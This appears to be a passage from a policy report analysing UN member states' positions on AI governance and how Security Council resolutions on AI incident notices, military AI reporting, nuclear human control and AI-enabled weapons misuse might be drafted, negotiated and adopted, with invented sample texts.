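The United States supported the resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its modest successor a year later, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A new administration had taken office between the two votes, so a government's record from before its last election is not a reliable guide for drafters.

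#### No nuclear-armed state voted for human control

Four of the permanent members had already endorsed human control over nuclear use. Yet RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes that no nuclear-armed state voted for the nuclear resolution. Six voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The wording may explain part of this. The Assembly "demanded" human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated, which is broader than a promise that a person will make the decision to launch. Some non-nuclear states also hesitated. Japan abstained after weighing the opportunities of AI against its risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

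Paragraph 7 is narrower and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and the launch order. France and the United Kingdom might accept it despite their 2025 votes. But those votes show that a government can repeat a principle for years and still oppose other states' efforts to put it in writing.

#### Two votes that were partly about something else

In August 2025 the Assembly agreed on the Scientific Panel's terms by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, and the United States did not force a vote. When the Assembly later voted on the panel's 40 members, only the United States and Paraguay voted no. American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and complained about how the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine abstained because one of the members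 was Russian. More than 70 states did not vote at all.

Russia's draft of November 2026 is the strangest case because Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries opposed it, although most Western governments had supported creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The draft's title expresses support for both bodies, according to 72news, a Russian news site. Sputnik reported Chumakov as saying that the differences were especially clear over technology sharing and development assistance. The sponsors may also have mattered, since Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea joined Russia in sponsoring the draft. Another Russian site, Nakanune, names Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters but does not list the opponents, which is why the table has "probably".

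The 57 votes against therefore suggest that a Council text from Russia, or one sponsored only by Western states, would start with a disadvantage that had little to do with its contents. They are weak evidence of opposition to UN work on civilian AI.

Votes also don't show what negotiators removed beforehand. Security Council Report describes how negotiators cut a paragraph on the risks of digital technologies, including military AI, from the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration that world leaders adopted in September 2024. A month later, Council members dropped the word "anticipate" and references to expert advice from their statement on science. Members found it easier to agree that technology matters to peace than to agree on what the Council should do about it.

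### The United States

Michael Kratsios told the Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control superintelligence, and that a global regulator will not secure a prosperous future. He said American representatives would regulate for Americans, and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." The quotations are in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

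The United States objects mostly to the forum. In the same speech, Kratsios said that his government had worked with frontier laboratories on testing new models and had set up clearinghouses for repairing software vulnerabilities. These resemble measures that Altman and Amodei asked the Council to support. The United States also has a substantive objection to slowing down. Kratsios said that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause" development, according to dpa-AFX.

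US actions that week fit this reading. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected global control of AI, but by the end of the week his government had agreed to the incident channel with China.

Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy. Trump's remark on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" clearly conflicts with the channel. Kratsios's speech conflicts with it less than it seems to, because the channel creates no regulator and gives no third country a say.

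The United States does not object to every Council discussion of technology, and it was willing to use the Council when the subject was a rival's advantage. In March 2026 it convened a briefing on energy and critical minerals, including those that AI and robotics need. According to Security Council Report, the American concept note warned that a highly concentrated market could enable political coercion. China dominates much of that market.

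The administration is firmer about military AI. In October 2026 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. A drafter should expect resistance to paragraphs 1 to 3 on those grounds alone, even if the measures take a harmless form.

At the Council's first AI meeting in 2023, before the present American government took office, the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. Lovelace returned to this concern in the panel debate, saying that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. A sentence protecting human rights might therefore gain a resolution a little support in Washington, but giving the Secretariat new powers would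 lose it much more.

Trump's preference for the term "superintelligence" could also cause a dispute over wording. A resolution could avoid this by using "AI systems" in the operative paragraphs and noting in the preamble that some states prefer another term.

### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the same September meeting for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). On military AI, he wanted states to be prudent, avoid an arms race and leave the final decision to humans, according to etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). These requests go well beyond the position Trump attributed to China the next day, when he claimed that it also wanted to leave AI where it is.

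Fu was most specific about access. He accused "certain major Powers" of using a technological monopoly to seek "digital hegemony", and objected to exclusive groups that force other countries to choose sides. He also promoted open-source AI. China would therefore oppose a testing rule that ended the publication of model weights, because it would affect both Chinese companies and the countries that use their models.

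China votes more cautiously than it speaks. It supported talks on military AI but abstained on the texts about nuclear command and autonomous weapons, the two that most directly affected its own forces. An abstention in the Council would not block a resolution, so China's abstentions are a better sign for a drafter than an American or Russian vote against.

China's support for the UN does not always extend to the Council. When members met in November 2024 to discuss ransomware attacks on hospitals, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and suggested using other forums. But in September 2025 it asked the Council to give priority to misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. Security Council Report's study includes both statements, which together suggest that China would accept paragraph 11, on weapons of mass destruction, more readily than a general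 duty to regulate companies.

China also has an alternative to the Council. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China can offer AI to developing countries through this organization without giving the United States a veto, so it does not need a Council resolution to do so.

### Russia

According to 尚 and 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador told the September meeting that each state should decide for itself how humans control AI, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would allow Russia to block an agreement in any forum. Keeping the dialogue between governments would limit the role of companies, three of whose leaders had just briefed the Council.

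Russia has questioned whether AI as a general subject falls within the Council's mandate and prefers larger forums. Its conduct on civilian AI is consistent with this, since it voted for the Scientific Panel and took its own draft to the Assembly. But it opposed both resolutions on military AI even in the Assembly, so on that subject it objects to the measure itself.

Russia supports some international rules. In October 2026 it proposed a General Assembly text favouring a legally binding treaty on cyber security, with an emphasis on national sovereignty, according to PressAfrik. France objected that Russia's conduct was incompatible with the principles it was advocating.

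Russia has said that until states solve the problem of identifying attackers, Council debates on cyber incidents may become an exchange of "unsubstantiated allegations". The text should address this concern, and paragraph 5 partly does so by letting the affected state ask for information without accusing anyone. A drafter could make that clearer by stating that an enquiry implies no finding of responsibility.

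### France and the United Kingdom

France is the permanent member most willing to use the Council. In the November debate its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, said that no state or company could deal with these dangers alone. According to Kilani's *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), he called for helping peacekeepers to counter disinformation, using new technologies in the work of sanctions committees, and keeping those technologies out of terrorists' hands. Paragraphs 20 and 21 would closely match these proposals. France supports the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so it would probably resist writing new rules on them in New York.

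British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council in September that governments "cannot outsource" the protection of their people to companies. He asked for testing, enough transparency for governments to assess what companies are doing, and better defences against incidents that testing fails to prevent, according to the speech published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

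Miliband did not say that the Council should require any of this. Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, and the G20 includes all five permanent members as well as Brazil and India. Britain's AI Security Institute also works closely with the United States, which gives Britain a reason to avoid a public dispute over a text the United States dislikes. Britain may therefore support the substance of paragraph 12 but prefer to pursue it outside the Council.

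### Elected members

None of the Security Council's ten elected members in 2026 voted against or abstained on the General Assembly's texts on military AI and autonomous weapons in December 2025. Their reasons for wanting the Council involved are more varied.

The joint statement of 31 December 2025 urged members to anticipate and address the risks of AI. Slovenia initiated it, and Denmark, France and Greece supported it (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). Slovenia's term on the Council ended that day. Once Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, France will be the only one of the four with a seat.

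Denmark has mostly emphasised practical uses of AI, such as monitoring sanctions and ceasefires. Somalia, which also leaves the Council in December, has asked for global standards on responsible use, regular threat assessments and investment in early warning. Both could support many of the tasks for UN bodies without taking a position on frontier models.

Pakistan has made some of the strongest demands. Its defence minister told the Council in 2025 that states should prohibit AI applications that lack meaningful human control, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, asked for confidence-building measures and said nobody should use AI to target nuclear command systems. A rule against such targeting would protect every nuclear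 power, but it would be especially valuable to Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker than India's.

Pakistan supports human control but abstained on the nuclear command resolution, so it may not accept every text on the subject. Shah, its permanent representative to the UN, also wanted the Council's discussions to lead to operational results, for instance in peacekeeping, according to a Turkish report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*.

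Among the members that stay into 2027, Latvia convened the latest debate and Bahrain signed the Paris Call. The Democratic Republic of the Congo hosts the peacekeeping mission for which the Council first authorised drones, so it would have a direct interest in paragraph 21 and in how missions consult host governments. A drafter should also check the voting records of the five incoming members, especially on the nuclear text, on which 44 states abstained.

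### India and other states outside the Council

India's position involves several of the seven questions. India is concerned about terrorists using AI. ETV Bharat reported that in November 2026 India also told the Council that it wanted to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and that it objected to "technology denial" through export controls and licensing. It also asked for more permanent seats on the Council. Without one, India usually cannot help direct any new power the Council gains, whereas China can.

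India might support a paragraph against terrorist misuse of AI if it added no binding duties and mentioned access to technology for peaceful purposes. It would be much harder to persuade India to support a licensing system for frontier models.

Other governments have suggested a larger role for the Council. Security Council Report says that Morocco raised the idea of an approach like resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of non-state actors, and that Singapore saw a role for the Council in coordinating responses when AI has worsened a conflict. But Switzerland said in the 2024 cyber debate that developing rules of behaviour was the Assembly's job.

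For many developing countries, the main issue is participation. In 2025 Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing states, asked for their "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance and for help building capacity. Paragraph 15 offers help but gives them no part in writing the rules. Showing them an early draft would take the sponsors some time, but it would address more of these countries' concern than adding another sentence about inclusion.

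### Four measures and three kinds of state

The assessment below is the author's reasoning and does not report any government's stated position. It imagines three states:

- a leading AI power, with frontier developers, nuclear weapons and a veto;
- a middle power that exports armed drones but buys its most capable AI models abroad;
- a country that imports nearly all its AI and has small armed forces and few technical officials.

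Three of the measures are the draft paragraphs on incident notices, testing, and reports on military AI. The fourth is the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

| Measure | Leading AI power | Middle power with an arms industry | Country that imports its AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices (paragraphs 4 to 6) | Accept, without the UN list | Support | Support, with help to meet deadlines |
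| Testing before release (paragraph 12) | Oppose in the Council | Support, with conditions | Support, if access is protected |
| Reports on military AI (paragraphs 1 to 3) | Accept only as an invitation | Support, but withhold some answers | Support, but perhaps report late |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Oppose | Oppose, or refer to Geneva | Usually support |

#### Incident notices

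The leading AI power would have to send more notices than most states because more of the developers are on its territory. It could catch some cheating by its rivals, but only when it discovered an intrusion itself. The exemption for military information would protect most of its secrets, although a quick reply would reveal how closely its government watches its companies. The state would need a law like the one in paragraph 14, but would have to spend very little. The measure would not restrict its access to technology.

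The leading power's main remaining doubt is about the Secretary-General's list, because it gives the UN a continuing role. But the leading power also has the most to lose if a rival mistakes an accident for an attack, so it will probably accept paragraphs 4 and 5 and ask to remove the list from paragraph 6. Without the list, the drafter would lose the main public check on whether states reply.

The measure would clearly help the middle power more than it would burden it. The middle power would receive more notices than it sent, and its cyber agency could probably answer an enquiry at night. The importing country would also benefit from receiving more notices than it sent, but it might struggle to meet the two-hour deadline, particularly if a foreign company had rented a data centre there. Letting the country name a regional partner as its contact point would help.

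#### Testing before release

The leading power may already test models at home and still refuse to let the Council decide when or how they are tested. It also cannot be sure that a rival will test honestly, and a 30-day delay would matter in a close race. Changing "calls upon" to "invites" would reduce the legal objection but not the commercial one.

The middle power has no frontier developer to protect today but may hope to have one. It would ask whether the threshold would rise as computing became cheaper, and whether its officials could see the test results for models its own ministries buy. The importing country would ask whether a foreign authority could use a failed test as an excuse to keep a model from poor countries. A sentence saying that states should not use test results to discriminate between foreign customers would help with both concerns, though it would be hard to enforce.

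#### Reports on military AI

The form would reveal little, so the leading power would object mainly to discussing military AI at the UN. It might tolerate an invitation it could ignore.

The middle power has a commercial reason to take part, because a published policy may reassure foreign buyers of its drones. But if it has no legal review, the form would show that, so it might answer "withheld" to question 3. The importing country has little to hide, and the report would take it only about ten hours. If it fails to report, the cause will probably be administrative, and the offer of help in question 8 gives it a reason to reply.

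#### A ban on weapons that target people

Under a ban, the leading power would give up weapons it might want in a war, with no reliable way to check that its rivals had done the same. The middle power would also lose products it could sell. If its customers could buy similar drones from a country that ignored the ban, those lost sales wouldn't make anyone much safer. To avoid the embarrassment of refusing, the middle power could argue that the subject should be handled in Geneva.

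The importing country would usually gain from the ban, since it is more likely to face the banned weapons than to build them. A government that uses imported drones to fight an insurgency is an exception. Support from countries that neither make nor use these weapons would help establish a norm, but it would not show that the ban could restrain the states that do.

These answers could change quickly. If a foreign AI agent shut down an electricity grid in the leading AI power, that country's government might want the UN list it had just rejected. If the middle power went to war with a larger neighbour, it would probably withdraw from any limit on its drones that it had accepted in peacetime.

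## Putting a text together and getting it adopted

The positions described so far become votes only through negotiation, which in the Council is short, mostly private and run by whichever member wrote the draft. Two recent drafts on new subjects failed despite receiving twelve and thirteen votes in favour.

### From first draft to vote

The penholder is the Council member that writes a draft and leads the talks on it. Any member can take this role, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States still hold it on most subjects, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026). Elected members can also get a resolution adopted. In June 2026 Denmark and Pakistan, with support from more than 150 countries, won a unanimous vote for resolution 2823, on accountability for attacks on peacekeepers, according to Global Issues' *New Security Council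 resolution upholds accountability for attacks against peacekeepers* (2026).

AI has no settled penholder. Latvia is an obvious candidate because it convened the November debate. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* also reports that Latvia's ambassador said the Council does not intend to write global rules for AI, a reassurance sceptical governments will want repeated.

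There is no fixed procedure, but a draft usually goes through these steps:

1. The penholder sounds out the permanent members, sometimes with an early text, and then the elected members.
2. It emails a "zero draft" to all fifteen. Their diplomats meet, often at the penholder's mission, and go through the text line by line.
3. It puts a revised draft "under silence". The text stands unless a member objects by a deadline, which should be at least 24 hours away. An objection, known as breaking silence, is not a veto, but it usually means more talks.
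4. It puts the final draft "in blue", which means ready for a vote, often within a day. The name comes from an office photocopier that had only blue ink, according to the UN.
5. Members vote on any amendments and then on the draft, by a show of hands.

Renewing a peacekeeping mandate takes roughly two to three weeks from zero draft to vote. A penholder may keep the talks short so that others have less time to add difficult issues. This would be a poor tactic for a resolution on AI, because most delegations have to consult several ministries at home, and a government that has had no time to study a paragraph will ask to delete it.

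### Counting to nine

A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. The Charter refers to the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long allowed them to abstain, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in its Namibia opinion.

If all five permanent members vote in favour, the sponsors need the votes of four of the ten elected members. Each permanent member that abstains adds one to that number. If the United States, China and Russia all abstained on an AI text, it would need the votes of France, Britain and seven elected members. It would then fail without a veto if four elected members did not vote in favour.

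Permanent members can abstain to record objections without blocking a resolution, as China and Russia did on Resolution 2826 in July 2026. The resolution extended the Secretary-General's monthly reporting on Houthi attacks in the Red Sea by six months and passed by 13 votes to 0. Russia saw no added value in it, since nobody had recorded an incident involving a commercial ship there since September 2025. According to the UN (2026), China recalled that the United States had begun military operations against Yemen after the Council first asked for the reports.

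The United States and Greece jointly lead the drafting of Security Council texts on the Red Sea, so the United States does not object to every UN reporting task. But its representative warned that the reports must not become "just another United Nations paper exercise".

The count changes on 1 January 2027, when Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, according to the UN's *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe*.

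Of the states joining the Council, Austria is the most useful to a drafter. The UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists it as an original sponsor of the General Assembly's text on AI in nuclear command, and its term runs to the end of 2028. Trinidad and Tobago hosted a Caribbean conference on autonomous weapons in 2023. Kyrgyzstan is a military ally of Russia, so its vote may be harder to win for a text Russia dislikes.

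### The climate draft of 2021

In 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed the Council's first general resolution on climate change and security. It would have requested a report from the Secretary-General within two years on how climate change affected the conflicts on the Council's agenda, and encouraged peace missions to employ specialists. It would have imposed no duties on governments. Germany had prepared a more ambitious draft in 2020 but dropped it after the first Trump administration said it would block any such text.

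Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) describes the talks on a draft resolution on climate and security. At a meeting on 11 October, twelve members wanted only minor changes. China, India and Russia doubted that the Council should deal with the subject, and Russia said it would not discuss the text further. All three broke silence after 29 November with nearly identical letters. The drafters then removed a line about a possible special representative, but this made no difference. On 13 December, twelve members voted for the draft, India voted against it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

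Russia's ambassador objected to a "generic, automatic connection between climate change and international security", according to the UN's verbatim record, *8926th meeting* (2021). He called the approach a ticking time bomb because it could give the Council a pretext to take up almost any country. He also doubted that peacekeepers with a little training could judge the effects of climate change, and said the work belonged to the UN's climate convention. India complained that the draft would give responsibility to a body that neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries, according to the UN's summary.

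Most of this speech would still make sense with "AI" in place of "climate change". The General Assembly's panel and dialogue would take the place of the climate convention, and any country with computers could be a subject for the Council. But the case for involving the Council is stronger on AI, because its supporters can cite particular break-ins, with dates and victims.

The draft had 113 co-sponsors, well over half the UN's membership. Russia replied that 80 countries had not signed. Kenya voted in favour but did not co-sponsor, because it saw risks in passing such a text without broad agreement. Co-sponsors are good evidence of support, but they did not persuade Russia, a permanent member that objected to the forum.

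### The outer space draft of 2024

Japan and the United States proposed a narrower draft in 2024. It affirmed the existing duty of parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and called on states not to develop such weapons for that purpose.

The text restated existing law, but it could still look like an accusation because in February the United States had accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which Russia denied. Washington might likewise see an accusation in an AI resolution whose preamble recounted the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, so a drafter should describe the type of event without naming the companies.

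The zero draft went out on 14 March. China and Russia broke silence on 11 April, and Russia then proposed an amendment that called for measures against weapons of any kind in space and for a binding treaty. The sponsors had already offered a compromise, a paragraph on the need for further measures that could include binding agreements. Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) gives the results of 24 April:

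| Text | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian amendment | 7 | 7 | 1 (Switzerland) |
| Draft by Japan and the United States | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 (China) |

Council members split over the amendment exactly as they had over an identical paragraph in an Assembly committee six months earlier. All thirteen that supported the American and Japanese draft had also supported a British text on responsible behaviour in space, which China and Russia opposed. Assembly votes predicted Council votes very well, and a drafter can use the Assembly's voting record on AI in the same way, except where a government has changed since.

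A drafter should also prepare for amendments, because members vote on them before the main text. An amendment on AI would probably concern developing countries' access to technology, and many elected members would find such an amendment awkward to oppose. Including a sentence on access from the start is safer.

### A text confined to UN tasks

The three texts below are invented and mostly shorten paragraphs from earlier sections. Each would also need a preamble.

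> A1. *Invites* Member States to name a contact point for AI incidents in the UN directory of cyber contacts by 31 December 2027;
>
> A2. *Requests* the Secretary-General to test these contact points every year and tell the Council how many answered within two hours;
>
> A3. *Requests* the Secretary-General to report by 30 September 2027 on each situation on the Council's agenda in which AI has affected the fighting, the safety of civilians or compliance with sanctions;
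>
> A4. *Invites* the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to brief the Council every year on findings that bear on international peace and security;
>
> A5. *Requests* the Secretary-General to appoint an expert in AI and digital forensics to assist the sanctions panels;
>
> A6. *Decides* to review these tasks by 31 December 2029.

Negotiators would probably drop A4 first. The United States objects to the panel and so is unlikely to give it a regular place in the Council. The loss would be small, because any Council president can invite the panel's co-chairs to a meeting, as France invited Bengio. A sponsor might even include A4 to have something to concede.

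A3 is more valuable but also at risk, because the report it asks for closely resembles the one in the climate draft. China and Russia said in 2021 that they preferred to look at particular countries or regions, so the sponsors could replace "each situation" with "Libya and Somalia", where UN experts have already reported on autonomous weapons and on Al-Shabaab's use of AI. The report would be much narrower, but Russia would find it harder to say that the Council was creating a new theme.

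Russia's vote is the main uncertainty. Russia vetoed a climate text about as modest as text A, but it has since abstained on reports it considered useless. If it abstained again, text A could probably pass in early 2027 without A4.

### A text with notices, reports and a nuclear rule

> B1. *Calls upon* each Member State to name a contact point for AI incidents by 31 December 2027;
>
> B2. *Calls upon* each State that has reason to believe that an AI system developed in or operated from its territory has entered or disrupted an ICT system in another State without authorisation to notify that State in writing within 72 hours, and by telephone within 2 hours if the event has disrupted an essential service or reached a military or nuclear network;
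>
> B3. *Calls upon* each State to answer an enquiry about such an event within 24 hours, and *affirms* that an enquiry, notice or reply implies no finding or admission of responsibility;
>
> B4. *Calls upon* each Member State to report to the Secretary-General by 31 January 2028, and every two years after that until 2034, on its rules for military AI, using the annexed form;
>
> B5. *Calls upon* each State that possesses nuclear weapons to ensure that only a human being can decide to use them and that no AI system can issue or alter a launch order, and to publish by 30 September 2027 the rule that puts this into effect;
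>
> B6. *Requests* the Secretary-General to publish every six months a list of the notices, enquiries and replies that States have reported, without technical details;
>
> B7. *Affirms* that nothing in this resolution requires a State to disclose military operations or capabilities, or limits what States may agree on autonomous weapons.

B4 would be the first measure to be dropped. The United States and Russia opposed even informal Assembly talks on military AI, and they would not want to report to the Council on the subject. Changing the verb to "invites" might keep the paragraph in the resolution, but the sponsors should probably move it to the Assembly, where similar texts have passed by large majorities.

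B5 would draw objections next, and from more states. No permanent member voted for the Assembly's broader nuclear text, and Russia would have to make a new commitment. One compromise would be to move the principle to the preamble and drop the deadline, so that the resolution records the nuclear powers' agreement without asking them to show compliance.

Washington would also want to delete the list in B6. Deleting it would leave something close to the channel the United States and China have agreed to set up between themselves. The second half of B3 is meant to reassure Russia.

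Seven paragraphs on three subjects also give delegations more to object to. A sponsor who mainly wants the notices would do better to submit only B1 to B3 and B7, which protects military secrets.

### A text under Chapter VII

> *Determining* that the use of AI by non-State actors to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons constitutes a threat to international peace and security,
>
> *Acting* under Chapter VII of the Charter of the United Nations,
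>
> C1. *Decides* that all States shall, within 24 months, make it a serious criminal offence for a non-State actor knowingly to use an AI system to develop, produce or acquire such a weapon, or knowingly to supply an AI system for that purpose, except in authorised research on protection against such weapons;
>
> C2. *Affirms* that the prohibitions required by paragraph 2 of resolution 1540 (2004) apply to activities carried out with the help of AI systems;
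>
> C3. *Decides* that each State in which a developer of frontier models operates shall require the developer, whether publicly or privately owned, to test each new model before release for its ability to help make such weapons;
>
> C4. *Decides* that each State shall report to the 1540 Committee on its laws under paragraphs C1 and C3 within 30 months;
>
> C5. *Urges* States in which such developers operate to answer requests for help with these laws within 90 days;
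>
> C6. *Affirms* that nothing in this resolution restricts access to AI for peaceful purposes.

C3 would be dropped in the first round of negotiations. It would order governments to regulate a lawful industry, and the United States, the country most affected, has a veto. Softening the order to "calls upon" would probably not keep C3 in the text.

Without C3, this text might be easier to pass than text B, although it looks more drastic. China has asked the Council to give priority to misuse of AI by terrorists, and C1 mostly restates what resolution 1540 already requires, which also means this version would change little.

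Some members would still object to the words "Acting under Chapter VII". In 2021 Russia's deputy ambassador warned that bringing that chapter into climate policy "might be very dangerous". If the sponsors had to remove the reference to Chapter VII, they could also drop C1 and C4 and keep C2, which interprets an order the Council has already given.

### Wording that no longer asks for anything

Negotiators rarely ruin a paragraph in one go. Suppose B2 begins as a request to notify the affected state within 72 hours. One delegation's cyber agency closes at weekends, so the deadline becomes "as soon as practicable". Another worries about trivial cases and adds "significant". A third has privacy laws to protect, and a fourth finds "notify" too formal. The result might be:

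> *Encourages* States to share information on significant AI incidents, as appropriate, as soon as practicable and in accordance with national law;

Each change has a respectable reason, but a government that told nobody for a year could still say it had complied. The Council's 2011 presidential statement on climate change is similarly hedged. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022) summarises it as saying that "possible" adverse effects "may, in the long run" aggravate "certain existing threats".

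Before negotiations begin, a sponsor should decide which words it will not give up. In a paragraph on notifications, these are the words that specify the recipient and the deadline. If members will not accept them, deleting the paragraph is better than keeping a weakened version, because Council drafters like to copy agreed language and the weak version would become the starting point for the next text.

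### A veto that makes the next attempt harder

A failed vote can leave the subject worse off. In 2022, opposition to climate wording blocked several presidential statements. After the outer space veto, Russia put forward its own draft on banning all weapons in space, and its defeat left both sides with a failed text to defend. *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that the vote on 20 May was 7–7–1, the same as on the amendment.

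The veto on climate did limited damage. Climate wording mostly survived in the mandates of peace operations in 2022, and the mandate for South Sudan added gender-sensitive assessments of climate risks as a new task. Council members' informal expert group on climate also kept working. A veto of an AI resolution would probably not end practical work on AI either, although it could lead members to contest each mention of AI in other texts on principle.

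Some sponsors may want to provoke a veto to show publicly who is blocking a resolution. That can make sense when the aim is to embarrass one country, but it makes little sense for incident notices, which are useless unless the United States, China and Russia are willing to respond to them. Ireland said it had not expected a veto in 2021, even though Russia had apparently signalled one in private. A sponsor of an AI resolution who receives a similar signal should postpone the vote.

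### Adopted and then forgotten

In August 2025 Secretary-General Guterres complained that Council resolutions were three times longer than 30 years earlier and were stretching his staff. Adopting a resolution that requests another set of reports on AI could easily add to their workload.

The Council's working rules encourage penholders to monitor what happens after adoption, but an elected member can do this only while it has a seat. Latvia's term ends on 31 December 2027. If it wrote text B and the Council adopted it in March 2027, the first national reports would be due a month after Latvia left. Latvia would need a partner that will still be on the Council, such as France, a permanent member, or Austria or Portugal, which have seats until the end of 2028.

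Short deadlines also help. Under text A, the first contact-point test could take place within a year of adoption, and a published result of, say, 40 answers out of 120 would give members something specific to discuss. The Red Sea reports stay on the agenda partly because the Council has to vote on them every six months. A six-month cycle would be too short for AI, since a permanent member could end the work at any renewal.

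### If a resolution is out of reach

| Fallback | Agreement needed | What it could carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Most of text A | Any member can block it |
| Joint statement | Only the signatories | The notices in B1 to B3, with their deadlines | Does not commit anyone else |
| Assembly resolution | A majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Reports on military AI, the nuclear rule, a definition of AI incidents | Cannot bind states |
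| Clause in a country-specific resolution | Nine votes and no veto | A3, A5 and AI tools for one mission | Covers one conflict and may expire with the mandate |

A presidential statement is a poor remedy for a veto, because the government that cast the veto would have to agree to the statement. It works better when a government accepts the content and dislikes only the legal form. In 2021, Russia proposed a presidential statement on the Sahel that mentioned climate change. Several members saw the proposal as a ploy to distract from the main draft, and the Council never adopted the statement. The Council has issued fewer presidential statements in recent years, and Security Council Report suggests this may be because tensions make consensus harder.

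Joint statements are easy to issue but commit others to little, as the four-country statement of December 2025 shows. A better one would contain a working arrangement in which, for example, twenty or thirty governments promise to exchange incident notices within 72 hours, starting the day after the statement is issued, and to publish what they have learned after a year. They could invite states outside the Council to join, including some of the 22 whose leaders called for testing in September. Without the United States and China, the group would miss most incidents that begin in a developer's laboratory, though its members could still send enquiries to both governments and record whether they replied.

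The Assembly suits measures that most states support but one or two permanent members oppose, such as the scientific panel. But the states that vote no are often those whose conduct matters most. A second Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command, for example, would not change the systems of the nuclear powers that did not support the first.

A clause in a country-specific resolution attracts the least attention and may be the easiest to obtain, because members want the rest of the resolution. China recommended this route for climate change in 2021, when it suggested that the Council deal with the subject through the conflicts already on its agenda. For the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a clause could read:

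> *Requests* the Secretary-General to include in his regular reports on the mission any evidence that armed groups have used AI to guide drones, choose targets or spread false information, and to state what the mission did in response;

The mission's staff already write these reports, so the clause would add little work, and the diplomats who negotiate the mandate would read the findings before the next renewal. The clause could not help with an AI agent that moves from a laboratory in one country to a power grid in another, since neither country is likely to have a UN mission.
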